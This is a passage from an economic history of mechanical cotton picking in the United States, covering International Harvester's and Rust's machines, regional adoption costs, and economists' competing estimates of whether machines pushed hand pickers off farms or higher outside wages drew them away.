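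Congress took up the question in 1947, when a cotton subcommittee held hearings that were published as the House Committee on Agriculture's *Study of agricultural and economic problems of the Cotton Belt* (1947). The study's first project was titled *Agricultural adjustments toward an efficient agriculture in the South* (1947). The title concerns how to reorganise Southern farms, whereas in 1936 people had asked how to protect croppers from the machine. The hearings began in July, five years after International Harvester had announced its picker and a year before it started commercial production. The subcommittee therefore had an easier task than anyone in 1936, because it no longer had to guess whether a picker would work.

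At the end of 1949 Johnson still cautiously listed the mechanical cotton picker among the forces "already on the horizon", although machines would pick a tenth of the crop two years later. He explained well why forecasts of farm change tended to go wrong. Drought and depression had for years kept farmers from making full use of improvements in machinery, seed and fertiliser, and the war then brought these into use all at once. He thought even an optimistic pre-war forecaster would probably have predicted less than half of the increase in output that followed. The cotton labour force changed in a similar way. Low wages and the lack of city jobs had kept people on the land through the 1930s, and when those conditions ended, five million people left American farms in five years.

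## The spread of machine picking, 1942–1972

According to Matthews, International Harvester announced in December 1942, when planters were already short of workers, that it had a cotton picker ready for production. The company took more than five years to start building it in quantity, and machines did not pick nine tenths of the American crop until about 1967.

### Harvester's machine

John Rust had given up on barbed spindles because he thought they would never let go of the cotton, Matthews recounts. Harvester used barbed spindles on the H-10-H, its 1942 model, but moistened them and used rubber doffers to strip off the cotton. Engineers mounted the picking unit on the back of a Farmall tractor, which the driver ran in reverse so that the unit went first. It picked one row at a time. Rotating drums carried the spindles into the plants, and after the doffers stripped off the cotton, suction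 and a blast of air moved it to a basket. The company's diagram, in Wisconsin Historical Society's *How the Cotton Picker Works*, lists these parts. A full basket held about 750 pounds of seed cotton, or half a bale.

Wartime steel shortages kept the machine scarce, and in 1943 the War Production Board refused Harvester permission to build a picker factory. *Economics of Mechanical Cotton Harvesting* (Hedges and Bailey, 1954) lists sales of 12 spindle pickers in 1941, 12 in 1942, 15 in 1943, 25 in 1944, and 75 a year from 1945 to 1947, for a total of 289. These machines lasted, unlike the Rusts'. One that Harvester built in 1943 stayed in use until 1959, according to Invention & Technology's *Old Red Cotton Picker*.

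On 2 October 1944 several hundred people watched eight Harvester machines pick 62 bales in a day at the Hopson plantation outside Clarksdale, Mississippi, according to WKNO's *International Harvester Cotton Picker* (2014). That is nearly eight bales per machine, compared with five for the Rust picker on its best day. WKNO also gives the machine's top speed as 1,000 pounds, or two bales, an hour, and equates it with the work of fifty people. The two bales must be a mistake, because at that speed the eight machines would have finished in four hours. Fifty people each picking 20 pounds an hour, WKNO's figure for a skilled worker, would gather 1,000 pounds of seed cotton, which makes two thirds of a bale. California growers later averaged a similar 1,021 pounds an hour on their first pass through a field.

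That year the Hopson plantation grew, on one 28-acre field, what *Time* called the first commercial cotton crop produced entirely by machine, from planting to baling. Workers took the fuzz off the seeds so that a planter could drop them singly, which made thinning unnecessary. A flamethrower burned the weeds between the rows without hurting the thicker cotton stems, and an aeroplane dropped a dust that made the leaves fall before the harvest. The cotton still graded lower than hand-picked cotton, but *Business Week* reported that the saving in labour more than made up for it.

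### When production began

Writers date the start of commercial production to 1947, 1948 or 1949, and the number of machines in the fields supports 1948. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, give April of that year. Growers had bought only 289 machines by the end of 1947, but Hedges and Bailey count about 475 at work in California in 1948 and cite an estimate of 600 to 650 in the Delta by that year. Harvester must have delivered nearly 800 machines in 1948, because Allis-Chalmers and Ben Pearson did not begin production until 1949 and John Deere until 1950. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas gives 1947, the year it says Harvester opened its Memphis plant. The plant's opening does not date the picker, however, because the plant also made balers, ploughs and cutters, and the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Memphis Foundry* has it running from 1946. Matthews gives 1949.

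Allis-Chalmers and Ben Pearson both built pickers based on John Rust's patents. After his bankruptcy, Rust redesigned his picker in 1943 and 1944, giving the spindles a rougher surface so that they held cotton more like Harvester's barbed spindles. He licensed the design to Allis-Chalmers, a Milwaukee manufacturer that made the pickers in Gadsden, Alabama. When Allis-Chalmers's exclusive rights ran out in 1949, he signed a second contract with Ben Pearson of Pine Bluff, Arkansas, a company known for bows and arrows, and moved there as its engineering consultant. Rust estimated that by 1953 Allis-Chalmers had made about 2,000 of his pickers and Ben Pearson 1,500. Harvester had sold 8,857 by the end of that year.

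Forecasters in 1936 had expected the picker far too soon, but once it was on sale, Harvester and government experts underestimated how widely it would be used. Heinicke and Grove found in Harvester's archives that the company's market researchers put the total potential market at 7,113 machines in 1947. The researchers raised the figure to more than 21,000 in 1951 and to 44,480 in 1953, and by 1963 the company had sold over 24,000 in the United States. Government experts thought Arkansas could harvest 10 percent of its crop by machine in 1955, but growers harvested 25 percent that way.

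### Whether a perfect picker would have sold in 1937

According to Matthews, Harvester's analysts estimated that a machine saved money when hand picking cost more than about $2.50 per 100 pounds of seed cotton. A study of 26 mechanical pickers in Mississippi in 1947, which Hedges and Bailey summarise, produced almost the same figure. Owning and running the machine cost $14.77 a bale, the cotton it left in the field was worth $13.00, and the lower grade of the cotton it picked reduced the crop's value by $7.90. The total of $35.67 a bale equals $2.42 per 100 pounds. Hand pickers were getting between $2.50 and $4.50 per 100 pounds.

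In the late 1930s they got barely 60 cents. Matthews therefore doubts that the Rusts could have succeeded even with a machine ready for mass production. Peterson and Kislev (1981), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, go further and argue that growers would have used picking machines widely before the war if farm wages had reached their post-war level earlier. They rely on an engineering review that found little change in the basic design since the late 1930s. That finding understates the breakdowns that stopped the Rusts in 1939, but the argument about wages does not depend on it.

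Comparing $2.50 with 60 cents makes the machine look worse than it was, however, because the figures come from different decades. Tractors, fuel and cotton were all much cheaper before the war, and cheaper cotton meant that growers lost less money to waste and low grades. Hedges and Bailey recalculated the cost of a 1949 California machine at 1938 prices. The cost fell 60 percent, from $1.86 per 100 pounds to 74 cents, while hand picking at 1938 wages cost 83 cents with supervision. They concluded that the machine would have paid even then.

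This result holds for irrigated land that yielded a bale and a half an acre and for a machine that picked 300 bales a season. The Mississippi machines averaged 109 bales, at a cost of $2.42 per hundred pounds. If that cost also fell by 60 percent, to about 97 cents, a Delta planter who could hire hand pickers for 60 cents would have paid over $5 more per bale to pick by machine.

A perfect picker, one that left no cotton behind and took in no trash, would have spared him the losses in the field and at the gin, but he would still have had to pay to own and run it. The cost of owning and running a picker fell by about half in the California calculation, and the same drop would bring the Mississippi figure to a little over 50 cents per 100 pounds. He would then have saved more than $1 a bale, or perhaps $130 a season, on a machine that cost thousands of dollars. If many of his neighbours had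 bought one too, the pickers they no longer needed would have been looking for work, and the rate for hand picking would probably have dropped below 60 cents.

So few Delta farmers would have bought even a perfect picking machine in 1937. California farmers would have bought it, because the picking rate there was 95 cents that year, but the West grew very little of the country's cotton in the 1930s.

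### From California to the Carolinas

The western states adopted the machine first, then the states around the Mississippi, then the Southeast. Heinicke and Grove date the start of adoption in each state from the year when machines permanently passed 10 percent of the harvest, and measure its speed by how many years it then took to reach 90 percent. The last column is the sum of the two, the year the state reached 90 percent.

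| Region | 10 percent by machine | 10–90 lag | 90 percent by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| West (Arizona, California, New Mexico) | 1951 | 11 years | about 1962 |
| Delta states (Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri) | 1953 | 14 years | about 1967 |
| Southeast | 1960 | 9 years | about 1969 |
| United States | 1951 | 16 years | about 1967 |

California was the quickest to adopt machine picking. It had 75 machines in 1947 and about 3,700 in 1951, when they picked 54 percent of its crop. The machine-picked share reached 10 percent in Louisiana in 1951, in New Mexico in 1952, and in Alabama and South Carolina only in 1961. Peterson and Kislev put the national share at 6 percent in 1949, 78 percent in 1964 and 100 percent in 1972.

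Sixteen years is a short time for a new technology to spread. Heinicke and Grove cite a survey of 265 innovations that took an average of 41 years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption. The tractor took much longer than the picker, and the car took less time.

The cost of picking accounts for much of the order. Earlier economists had compared machine costs with the piece rate paid to pickers, which left out what growers spent on recruiting workers, driving them to the fields and housing them. Grove and Heinicke added those expenses to the cost of hand picking, and they included lost cotton, lower grades and extra ginning in the cost of machine picking. The table gives their figures for selected years in cents per pound of lint at 1960 prices (one cent a pound is $5 a bale).

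| Year | West, machine | West, hand | Delta states, machine | Delta states, hand | Southeast, machine | Southeast, hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6.9 | 13.1 | 9.4 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| 1951 | 7.3 | 16.1 | 11.1 | 13.6 | 14.5 | 12.1 |
| 1953 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 8.9 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| 1955 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| 1957 | 5.6 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 9.2 |
| 1959 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
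| 1961 | 3.7 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| 1964 | 3.3 | 10.5 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

In 1949 a western grower could save $31 a bale by picking with a machine instead of by hand. In the Southeast, hand picking was cheaper in nine of the twelve years from 1949 to 1960. Machine picking was cheaper there in every year from 1961, which is when growers in the region began to buy the machines in large numbers.

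Rising yields did much to lower the cost of machine picking. A machine takes about as long to cover a poor acre as a good one, so higher yields spread the same expense over more bales. In the California study, a machine working 500 hours a season picked a bale for $20.15 on land that yielded 0.75 bales an acre, and for $11.32 on land that yielded 1.75 bales. The average American yield rose from 273 pounds of lint an acre in the late 1940s to 475 in the early 1960s, as growers used stronger fertiliser and, because federal programmes limited their acreage, kept their best land in cotton. In 1951 the experts were still predicting slow, steady gains in yield, which is one reason they underestimated the machine.

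In the Delta, machine picking was cheaper on average than hand picking in every year of the table, yet planters took fourteen years to go from 10 to 90 percent machine-picked. In 1957 machines picked only 17 percent of the crop in Mississippi.

### Hoes and herbicides

A planter in the humid South who bought a mechanical picker still needed workers to hoe the cotton in spring and early summer. If he kept families on his land for the hoeing, they could also pick in October, and they cost him little beyond their wages, unlike workers trucked in from town or from Texas. Replacing these families with a machine at harvest therefore saved him less than the difference in average cost between hand and machine picking.

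Before the war, it seemed for a time that machines would take over hoeing before picking. In 1938 Time described the Dixie Cotton Chopper as having nearly as many social implications as the Rust picker and noted that, unlike the picker, it was selling. The chopper was a two-wheeled cart with rotating blades underneath that cut surplus seedlings out of the row. A man with a hoe thinned about an acre a day. The one-row chopper thinned twelve acres a day, and the two-row model, pulled by a tractor, thinned four acres an hour. Its makers sold 403 in 1937 at $157.50 each and planned to build 2,500 in 1938.

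The chopper could thin cotton, but it left weeds among the remaining plants, and in the wet South more came up all season. Grove and Heinicke write that hoes were the best way to thin and weed the crop until the late 1950s. Growers then began to spray one chemical at planting, which held back weeds for a month under the right conditions, and others later to kill the weeds that came up. In their later article they date satisfactory methods to the 1960s. Both dates are consistent with the change in the Southeast, where growers went from hand picking to almost complete mechanisation within nine years of 1960. Growers in the drier West had never faced this obstacle, because they had fewer weeds and tractors could deal with most of them.

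### Gins, slopes, small farms and rain

Machine-picked cotton reached the gin with more trash and moisture than hand-picked cotton, and gins without the right equipment turned it into poor lint. In western Fresno County and its neighbours, machine-picked bales were worth $1.47 less than hand-picked ones at one gin in 1949 and $13.34 less at another. Hedges and Bailey attributed the difference between the gins to their equipment and their operators' experience. Congress had already funded work on the problem in 1946, when it doubled federal spending on farm research. Scientists in the resulting programme redesigned gins and bred and spaced cotton plants to suit the machine, and from 1947 they met manufacturers and growers every year to compare results.

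Some farms were too steep for the picker. One grower in the North Carolina Piedmont returned his to the dealer because of the slopes and narrow terraces.

Small fields were a more common difficulty, since about half the cost of machine picking in California was fixed overhead. Picking cost $12.29 a bale with a machine that harvested 200 acres in a season, and $21.55 with one that harvested 50. Hedges and Bailey advised anyone with less than 100 acres of cotton to hire a machine. Hiring was easy in the West, where a rental market developed early and contractors brought about 400 machines into California for the 1951 harvest. The four machines in an early North Carolina study averaged only 44 bales a season, at $26.70 a bale, not counting any loss of grade.

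Rain and dew limited the hours a machine could work. In the South, dew stopped picking in the mornings and evenings, and wet fields stopped it for days. Growers in the West had three times as many hours for their harvest as planters in the Delta and five times as many as growers in the Southeast, according to *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization* (Heinicke and Grove, 2005). The Delta's 1957 and 1958 harvests were so wet that the share picked by machine fell. In those years the federal Soil Bank programme was also paying growers to take land out of cotton, which left more hand pickers competing for less work.

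### Mexican contract workers

Growers who could not find enough local pickers could also hire Mexican men on temporary contracts under the bracero programme, an agreement between the US and Mexican governments. Planters in the Mississippi and Arkansas Deltas brought in more than 300,000 braceros between 1948 and 1964, nearly a tenth of the total, according to the conference paper *Somos Amantes Del Trabajo*. Braceros cost planters more than local workers did, because the contracts obliged employers to provide transport, housing and set terms of pay.

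Braceros allowed growers to put off buying a machine, but they probably did not delay mechanisation much. The 300,000 men who came over seventeen seasons averaged about 18,000 a year. If each picked 130 pounds a day for sixty days, they gathered about 94,000 bales a year, less than a fifth of what the average cotton state was still picking by hand in those years. The 2005 study by Heinicke and Grove found that the growing number of braceros before 1959 offset only about 1 percent of the decline in hand picking in the West. Hand picking there cost twice as much as machine picking, so growers had good reason to mechanise whether or not they could get Mexican labour.

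When the bracero programme for Mexican farm workers ended in 1964, employers across American farming adopted labour-saving machinery and did not raise domestic workers' wages, according to NBER's *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017). The programme's end can have had little effect on cotton picking in California, where machines already picked 97 percent of the crop.

### Whether Southern institutions held the machine back

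The Delta states reached 10 percent machine picking two years after the West and seven years before the Southeast. This timing is evidence against the explanation, common among historians, that Southern customs delayed mechanisation. Heinicke and Grove tested three such customs in their 2008 article: paternalism, under which some landowners felt bound to keep employing the families on their land; racial discrimination, above all in schooling; and attachment to tradition. Planters in the Delta states and the Southeast shared these customs, so if customs had delayed the picker, both regions should have adopted it at about the same time and well after the West.

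The choice of threshold helps this argument. They acknowledge that, measured at 20 percent, the two gaps are about four years each. But customs common to the whole South still cannot explain a four-year gap within it.

They also compared twelve states from 1949 to 1964. Machine costs fell by about 4 percent in an average year, and a fall of that size went with a rise of nearly two percentage points in the share of cotton picked by machine. The share actually rose by an average of 4.3 points a year. They had to use schooling as a measure of discrimination, with figures only from 1950 and 1960, and its estimated effect ranged from negative to strongly positive depending on the lag they assumed. On the average estimate, schooling could account for 86 percent of the gap in mechanisation between California and Louisiana in 1951, but machine costs could account for about 90 percent of the same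 gap, so the data cannot separate the two effects. Schooling does not explain differences within the South. Adults in Louisiana and South Carolina had the same median schooling in 1950, yet Louisiana passed 10 percent machine picking ten years before South Carolina.

Evidence from individual plantations gives paternalism a little more support. Hopson picked its whole crop by machine from 1944, while Lee Wilson and Company, which had 50,000 acres in Arkansas and presumably as much money and information, did not start machine picking until the late 1950s. Some plantation operators told researchers that they bought machines only to replace workers who had already left. But herbicides also became available in the late 1950s, and a planter who still needed workers to hoe weeds had a practical reason to keep them.

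Heinicke and Grove conclude that Southern institutions did little to slow the machine once it was on the market, though they may have delayed its invention. This convincingly answers the claim that planters turned down a profitable machine. It does less to explain why the machine took so long to become profitable in the Southeast, because the cost comparison takes the low price of Southern labour as given, and Gavin Wright argues that Southern politicians had deliberately kept it low. In 1949, hand picking cost 10.7 cents a pound in the Southeast and 13.1 cents in the West, partly because western growers had to transport and house so many migrants. A machine would have cost a Southeastern grower $2 a bale more than hand picking that year, but it would have saved him $10 a bale if he had faced the western price.

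## Whether the machine pushed workers out or higher wages drew them away

In the twelve states where growers relied on spindle pickers, the amount of cotton harvested by hand fell by about 9 percent a year between 1949 and 1964, or roughly three quarters in all. The people involved gave opposite reasons for the decline, and some remembered machines displacing workers. "That was the time we was told to leave the farm," Mae Bertha Carter recalled of the years when growers brought in the machines. A tenant in Humphreys County, Mississippi, remembered that the machines came around 1950 and picked more of the crop each year, until hand pickers worked only the ends of the rows and eventually lost that work too.

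Planters and dealers remembered a shortage of workers. Planter after planter insisted to researchers touring the Delta in the early 1950s that machines had not displaced a single family on his land. Jere Nash Sr., who founded the Delta Implement Company, said in 1977 that the picker "did not displace workers, but did replace them". In South Carolina, 75 to 100 growers bought machines in 1950 in case hand pickers ran short, then went on harvesting by hand.

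Grove and Heinicke, who collected these accounts, do not try to settle the question with them, and doing so would be hard. A planter who evicted nobody could still stop sending a truck to town for day labourers, and he had no reason to find out what they did next. Economists have looked at wages instead.

### What the picking wage can show

Suppose a district has 1,000 hand pickers who earn $3 per 100 pounds. If its growers buy machines, they want fewer pickers at that price, and the pickers compete for the remaining work. The district might end up with 600 pickers at $2.50. Now suppose nobody buys a machine, but a factory opens nearby and hires away some of the pickers. Growers still need to harvest their crop, so they bid against each other for the rest, and the district might end up with 600 pickers at $3.50. The district loses 400 pickers in both cases, so an observer can tell only from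 the wage whether demand for pickers fell (push) or the supply of them did (pull).

If machines reduce the demand for pickers while better pay elsewhere draws them away, the change in picking wages shows which effect is stronger, but doesn't rule out the other. In the 1940s, real pay for picking in Mississippi almost tripled while workers left, which suggests that higher wages elsewhere were the stronger effect. By Grove and Heinicke's figures, the real piece rate for picking then fell by 31 percent between 1949 and 1964, about twice as much as the price of cotton, which fell by 16 percent. On a simple supply-and-demand account, the demand for pickers must have fallen faster than the supply.

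Peterson and Kislev objected in 1981 that the piece rate is the wrong measure of pickers' wages. Pickers care about how much they earn in an hour, and they pick more per hour on heavier-yielding land because they spend less time dragging their sacks between bolls. In 1969 prices, the rate per 100 pounds fell from $4.05 in 1949–53 to $3.30 in 1959–63, but the hourly wage of hired farm workers in October, at the height of the harvest, rose from 89 to 98 cents. Peterson and Kislev assumed that pickers earned as much per hour as other farm hands, since anyone who could do one job could do the other.

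That assumption requires pickers to have sped up by 35 percent, from about 22 pounds an hour to about 30. Just to keep their hourly earnings level, they would have had to pick 23 percent faster. Such gains are possible, since average yields rose by 63 percent between the two periods, but the little direct evidence is against them. According to Heinicke and Grove, Delta growers complained that picking was getting slower because the best young men had gone to the cities and more of those left were women, children and older men. Records from Arizona show only a slight increase in speed. Pickers' hourly earnings therefore probably fell too, though by less than 31 percent.

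### From all push to all pull

The first econometric estimate, for the Delta, was Richard Day's *The Economics of Technological Change and the Demise of the Sharecropper*, published in 1967 and reprinted in a later book as Day (2009). Day used a recursive programming model, which works out the most profitable way to farm a district one year at a time, starting each year from the previous year's result. Unskilled labour was scarce enough in the 1940s to limit what planters could grow, but in the 1950s there was more of it than they could profitably use. Day concluded that people left in the 1950s more because they were pushed out than because higher wages drew them away, and Gavin Wright and other historians extended this conclusion to the whole Cotton Belt.

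Peterson and Kislev found two faults with Day's model. It had Mississippi harvesting its entire crop by machine in 1957, when the real figure was 17 percent, a gap far too wide for that year's wet harvest to explain. Day had also attributed the whole drop in employment to cheaper machines, although the real price of cotton fell by 15 percent between the first and second halves of the 1950s and cotton acreage by 37 percent. The second criticism is right that machines did not cause the whole drop, but it does not support the view that higher wages drew workers away. A grower who plants less cotton because the price is low needs fewer pickers, so he pushes workers out just as a grower who buys a machine does.

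Peterson and Kislev thought the answer had practical consequences. If machines had pushed people off the land, the companies and public laboratories that developed them shared responsibility for the social costs. If better jobs had drawn people away, government efforts to hold back machinery to save farm jobs would probably do more harm than good.

Their 1981 version covers twelve states from 1949 to 1964. It has one equation for how much picking growers wanted and one for how much workers offered. In these equations, a 1 percent rise in the farm wage made growers want 11 percent less hand labour and workers offer almost 5 percent more. Peterson and Kislev then multiplied the estimated effect of each cause by how much that cause had changed. Cheaper cotton reduced growers' demand for pickers by 4.9 percent a year, and cheaper machines reduced it by 0.9 percent. Higher yields raised it by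 5.9 percent, since a heavier crop takes more picking. These three effects cancelled out almost exactly, so rising factory wages accounted for 100 percent of the decline.

The result means that yields created about as many jobs as machines and low prices removed, not that machines took no jobs. The estimated effect of machine costs in that version was also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

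Peterson and Kislev's 1986 article put the split at 79 percent pull from higher wages and 21 percent push from machines. It extended the period back to 1930 and measured the cost of machine picking by what contractors charged. For most of those years no contractor offered the service, because hardly any machines existed. According to Grove and Heinicke, Peterson and Kislev estimated the 1930 charge by assuming that the ratio between the charges for picking cotton and harvesting wheat was the same as in 1949, then filled in the years between with a general index of machinery prices. Even after 1949, only Arizona regularly published charges for machine picking, and these did not account for the cotton that machines dropped or the lower grade of what they gathered.

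The longer period also includes the Second World War, when millions left for the army and the factories before picking machines could have displaced them. An estimate that averages those years with the 1950s should show that many workers were drawn away. It could be correct for 1930–64 as a whole but misleading about the years after the machines went on sale.

Holley (2000), in *The Second Great Emancipation*, also favoured pull. He argued that planters in the Delta mechanised after their labourers had moved away, and that the machine let the planters keep growing cotton. He used much the same framework as Peterson and Kislev, but only for the years after 1949 and with estimates of the cost of owning and running a machine. His split was more even than theirs, at 60 percent pull and 40 percent push. Heinicke (2002), in his review *Second Emancipation*, praised the book's documents but objected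 that Holley's piece rates leave out much of what hand labour cost a grower. He also objected that the county-level comparisons omit important variables and do not convincingly establish causes. Heinicke was then working on a rival estimate, but the first objection at least is sound.

### An estimate that puts demand first

Grove and Heinicke's 2003 article gives a rival estimate. It covers the same twelve states and years as Peterson and Kislev's first version, but uses new figures for the full cost of picking by hand. To measure what workers could earn elsewhere, it replaces the average factory wage with the earnings of labourers and machine operatives, averaged between the home state and the state where most of its migrants had gone. Nobody recorded pickers' hours, so Grove and Heinicke measured hand labour by the number of bales picked by hand.

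In Grove and Heinicke's model, growers' demand for pickers depends on pickers' pay, the cost of machine picking, the previous year's cotton price, the expense of organising a harvest, yields and two federal acreage programmes. The supply of pickers depends on their pay, wages outside farming, yields, and the work and pay available before the harvest. Pay and employment affect each other, so a simple comparison of the two would mix up growers' behaviour with workers'. Grove and Heinicke therefore used two-stage least squares, a standard method that uses only the changes in pay that outside factors predict.

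They estimated that for each 1 percent fall in the real cost of picking a pound by machine, growers wanted 1.587 percent less hand picking at any given wage. That cost fell by 4.14 percent a year, so by their estimate machines reduced demand for hand picking by 6.57 percent a year.

Hand picking did not fall by that full amount, because some pickers would accept lower pay and lower pay made them worth hiring. How much it fell depends on how strongly each side reacts to pay. Let *d* be the percentage by which growers cut their hiring when pay rises by 1 percent, and *s* the percentage by which workers offer more. Then:

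change in hand picking = (*s* × shift in demand + *d* × shift in supply) ÷ (*s* + *d*)

Grove and Heinicke's estimates were 0.19 for *s* and 0.03 for *d*. With a demand shift of −6.57 and no shift in supply, the formula gives a decline of about 5.7 percent a year (5.72 before rounding). Hand picking declined by 12.3 percent a year from 1952 to 1964, the years this version covers, so cheaper machines accounted for 47 percent of the decline.

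The same formula shows why the estimated pull of higher wages was so small. Rising wages outside farming reduced the supply of pickers by 4.07 percent a year, not much less than the machines' effect on demand. But a supply shift affects hand picking in proportion to *d*, which was almost zero. Growers who hardly cut hiring when wages rise will raise them as far as they must to get the crop in. So rising wages outside farming reduced hand picking by only 0.46 percent a year, or 4 percent of the decline.

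### How far the 47 percent can be trusted

That whole calculation depends on two small, imprecisely estimated numbers, *s* and *d*. Neither is statistically distinguishable from zero, nor is the effect of outside wages on the supply of pickers. Only the effect of machine costs on demand is firm, at between about 1.3 and 1.6 in every version that Grove and Heinicke report.

They illustrate this by leaving yields out of the demand equation, as both Peterson and Kislev, and Holley, had done in their later work. The machines' effect on demand is still 5.62 percent a year, but *d* rises from 0.03 to 0.72, so only about a fifth of that shift reaches employment. The machines' share of the decline falls from 47 to 10 percent, and the share due to outside wages rises from 4 to 26 percent.

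The demand equation should include yields, because a field with twice as much cotton needs more picking. Leaving yields out amounts to assuming that growers ignore the difference. The 10 percent figure for machines can be set aside for that reason, but the estimate's sensitivity to including yields is harder to dismiss.

The 47 percent version also predicts far too large a fall in pickers' pay. It implies that cheaper machines alone would have cut pay by 30 percent a year. Adding the effects of cotton prices, yields and outside wages reduces the predicted fall to about 16 percent a year, but pay actually fell by less than 3 percent a year. Growers and workers must have responded to wages more strongly than the estimates of 0.03 and 0.19 imply.

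Grove and Heinicke get round the problem in two ways. The first uses estimates of responses to pay from older studies of hired farm labour in the South, and attributes 32 percent of the decline in hand picking to machines, 13 percent to cotton prices and 10 percent to outside wages. The second leaves out the picking wage and relates the amount of hand picking directly to machine costs, cotton prices, yields and other factors. Machines then account for 56 percent of the decline, or 65 percent if the calculation also allows for factors specific to each year. But in these direct estimates higher factory wages go with slightly more hand picking, which makes no sense as a causal effect. Factory wages and cotton yields rose together, most of all in California, and the calculation cannot separate their effects. It may therefore overstate the role of machines by including some of the decline caused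 by higher outside wages.

The estimates are also shares of different things, which makes the older and newer ones look further apart than they are.

| Estimate | Years | Machines | Wages outside farming | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and Kislev, 1986 | 1930–64 | 21% | 79% | These two causes together |
| Holley | 1949–64 | 40% | 60% | These two causes together |
| Grove and Heinicke, yields in both equations | 1952–64 | 47% | 4% | Whole decline in hand picking |
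| The same, yields left out of demand | 1952–64 | 10% | 26% | Whole decline |
| The same, direct estimate | 1949–64 | 56% | Wrong sign | Whole decline |
| Heinicke and Grove, South | 1950–64 | 41% | 11% | Whole decline |
| Heinicke and Grove, West | 1950–64 | 31% | 8% | Whole decline |

In the fourth row, outside wages account for almost three quarters of the two causes' combined effect, close to Peterson and Kislev's 79 percent, but they explain only a quarter of the jobs that disappeared. "79 percent pull" therefore does not mean that four in five pickers left for better work.

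The newer shares do not add up to 100 percent either. Rising yields increased the need for pickers, which offset part of the effect of the other causes. In the main version of the estimates, the measured causes, including yields, together explain only 30 percent of the decline. That figure excludes one federal programme whose effect Grove and Heinicke could not express as a yearly rate.

### The Soil Bank

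Under the Soil Bank programme, the government paid farmers to take land out of cotton in 1956, 1957, 1958 and 1964. The payment came close to what an average acre would have earned after costs, without the risk of a bad season, so farmers with poorer land had more to gain from it. In 1958 farmers withdrew 4.9 million acres, equal to 29 percent of what they had planted two years earlier. Georgia growers planted only 43 percent of the cotton acreage that federal limits allowed them, and South Carolina growers 48 percent, compared with 96 percent in Arizona and 92 percent in California.

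Land that farmers withdrew under the Soil Bank needed no pickers. After allowing for machine costs, prices and the other causes, Grove and Heinicke found that hand picking was at least 13.8 percent lower in the Soil Bank years, about one and a half times the normal yearly decline. They had no figures by state for the withdrawn land, so they could only estimate how hand picking differed in those four years. The difference could reflect something else, such as the recession that began in 1957. But unemployment was almost as high in 1961 as in 1958, and there was no comparable drop in hand picking in 1961.

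The AAA, a similar programme in the 1930s, had also cut the need for labour by paying farmers to leave land idle. Limits on each farm's cotton acreage were in force for most of the 1950s but had almost no measurable effect from one year to the next. Grove and Heinicke suggest that most of their effect came all at once, when the government reimposed them in 1950.

When the payments stopped in 1959, planters in the Delta put much of their land back into cotton. Growers in the Southeast never fully did, because more of their land was marginal. A picker who had gone three autumns with little work may have moved away for good by then, so a temporary programme could have had permanent effects, but nobody has measured how many left for this reason. These pickers lost work because growers needed fewer hands, without being replaced by machines. Peterson and Kislev, like Holley, compared only machines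 with factory wages, so they had no category for these workers.

### Cotton prices and the difference between South and West

Heinicke and Grove repeated the analysis in 2005 for the South and the West separately, and the Southern results are the most believable of those compared here. They estimated that for each 1 percent rise in pay, growers cut hiring by 0.38 percent and workers offered 1.01 percent more labour. These estimates imply that cheaper machines lowered pay by just under 3 percent a year, instead of an impossible 30 percent, and reduced hand picking by 2.98 percent a year, or 41 percent of the total annual decline of 7.2 percent.

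Falling cotton prices account for another 24 percent in the South. Competition from synthetic fibres, foreign growers and the West pushed the price down. Western growers got twice as much cotton from an acre and produced a growing share of the crop. A farmer on poor land in Georgia could lose money at a price that was still profitable for a Californian. He might then turn the field over to pasture and dismiss his pickers without ever considering a machine. Machines in the West may have indirectly eliminated some Southern picking jobs by making Western cotton cheaper, and the 24 percent would include those jobs.

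Better pay outside farming explains about 11 percent of the Southern decline. It also supported the wages of those who stayed. Heinicke and Grove calculate that without it, Southern picking wages would have fallen by about 2 percent a year more than they did.

In the West hand picking declined much faster, by 18 percent a year. Machines reduced it by more than 5 percent a year, a larger effect than in the South but a smaller share of the total decline, 31 percent. Outside wages explain another 8 percent of the decline, and neither cotton prices nor the Soil Bank had a noticeable effect. More than half of the decline is unexplained. Heinicke and Grove suggest that Western pickers could easily move to other crops, such as melons, lettuce and tomatoes, which a measure of factory wages would miss. The Western figures are also less reliable than the Southern ones. They come from only three states,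 and growers there appeared to hire more pickers when pay rose, so Heinicke and Grove had to use estimates of responses to pay from earlier studies of the Pacific region.

### When the workers left first

All these estimates assume that the cost of machines fell for reasons unrelated to the labour market. But a shortage of workers could have led planters to buy machines, as the dealers and planters said. Testing this requires a case in which workers left for a reason that had nothing to do with machinery.

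*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2012) uses the Mississippi flood of 1927 to study what happened when workers left. The river broke through its levees in 145 places and covered 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross housed almost half the Black population of the flooded areas in refugee camps, which local planters in effect controlled. Guards beat people who tried to leave, and Black refugees had to work on the levees or the planters' farms. Planters applied to the Red Cross to have their workers sent back, but many families left for Chicago and other cities instead. That November an engineering journal reported that in districts where the flood had prevented a crop, two thirds to four fifths of the families had gone, and that "farm-machinery salesmen have been busy".

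Hornbeck and Naidu studied 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee, comparing flooded counties with others in the same state that had been similar before the 1927 flood. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen by 14 percent in flooded counties relative to the rest, and it did not recover. Planters at first replaced people with animals, and by 1930 flooded counties had about 14 percent more mules and horses. By 1940 their farm equipment was worth about 80 percent more than if they had followed the other counties. They also had more tractors, and the gap in equipment was wider in 1970, after the picker had arrived.

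Land beside the Mississippi might have mechanised sooner even without the flood because it differs from other land. To test this, Hornbeck and Naidu looked at counties near other large Southern rivers, which had not flooded, and found no such change there. Their results also hold after accounting for New Deal spending and for counties with many plantations. The gap between flooded and unflooded counties grew over time, whereas it should have been widest at first and then closed if farmers had simply bought modern equipment to replace what the water ruined.

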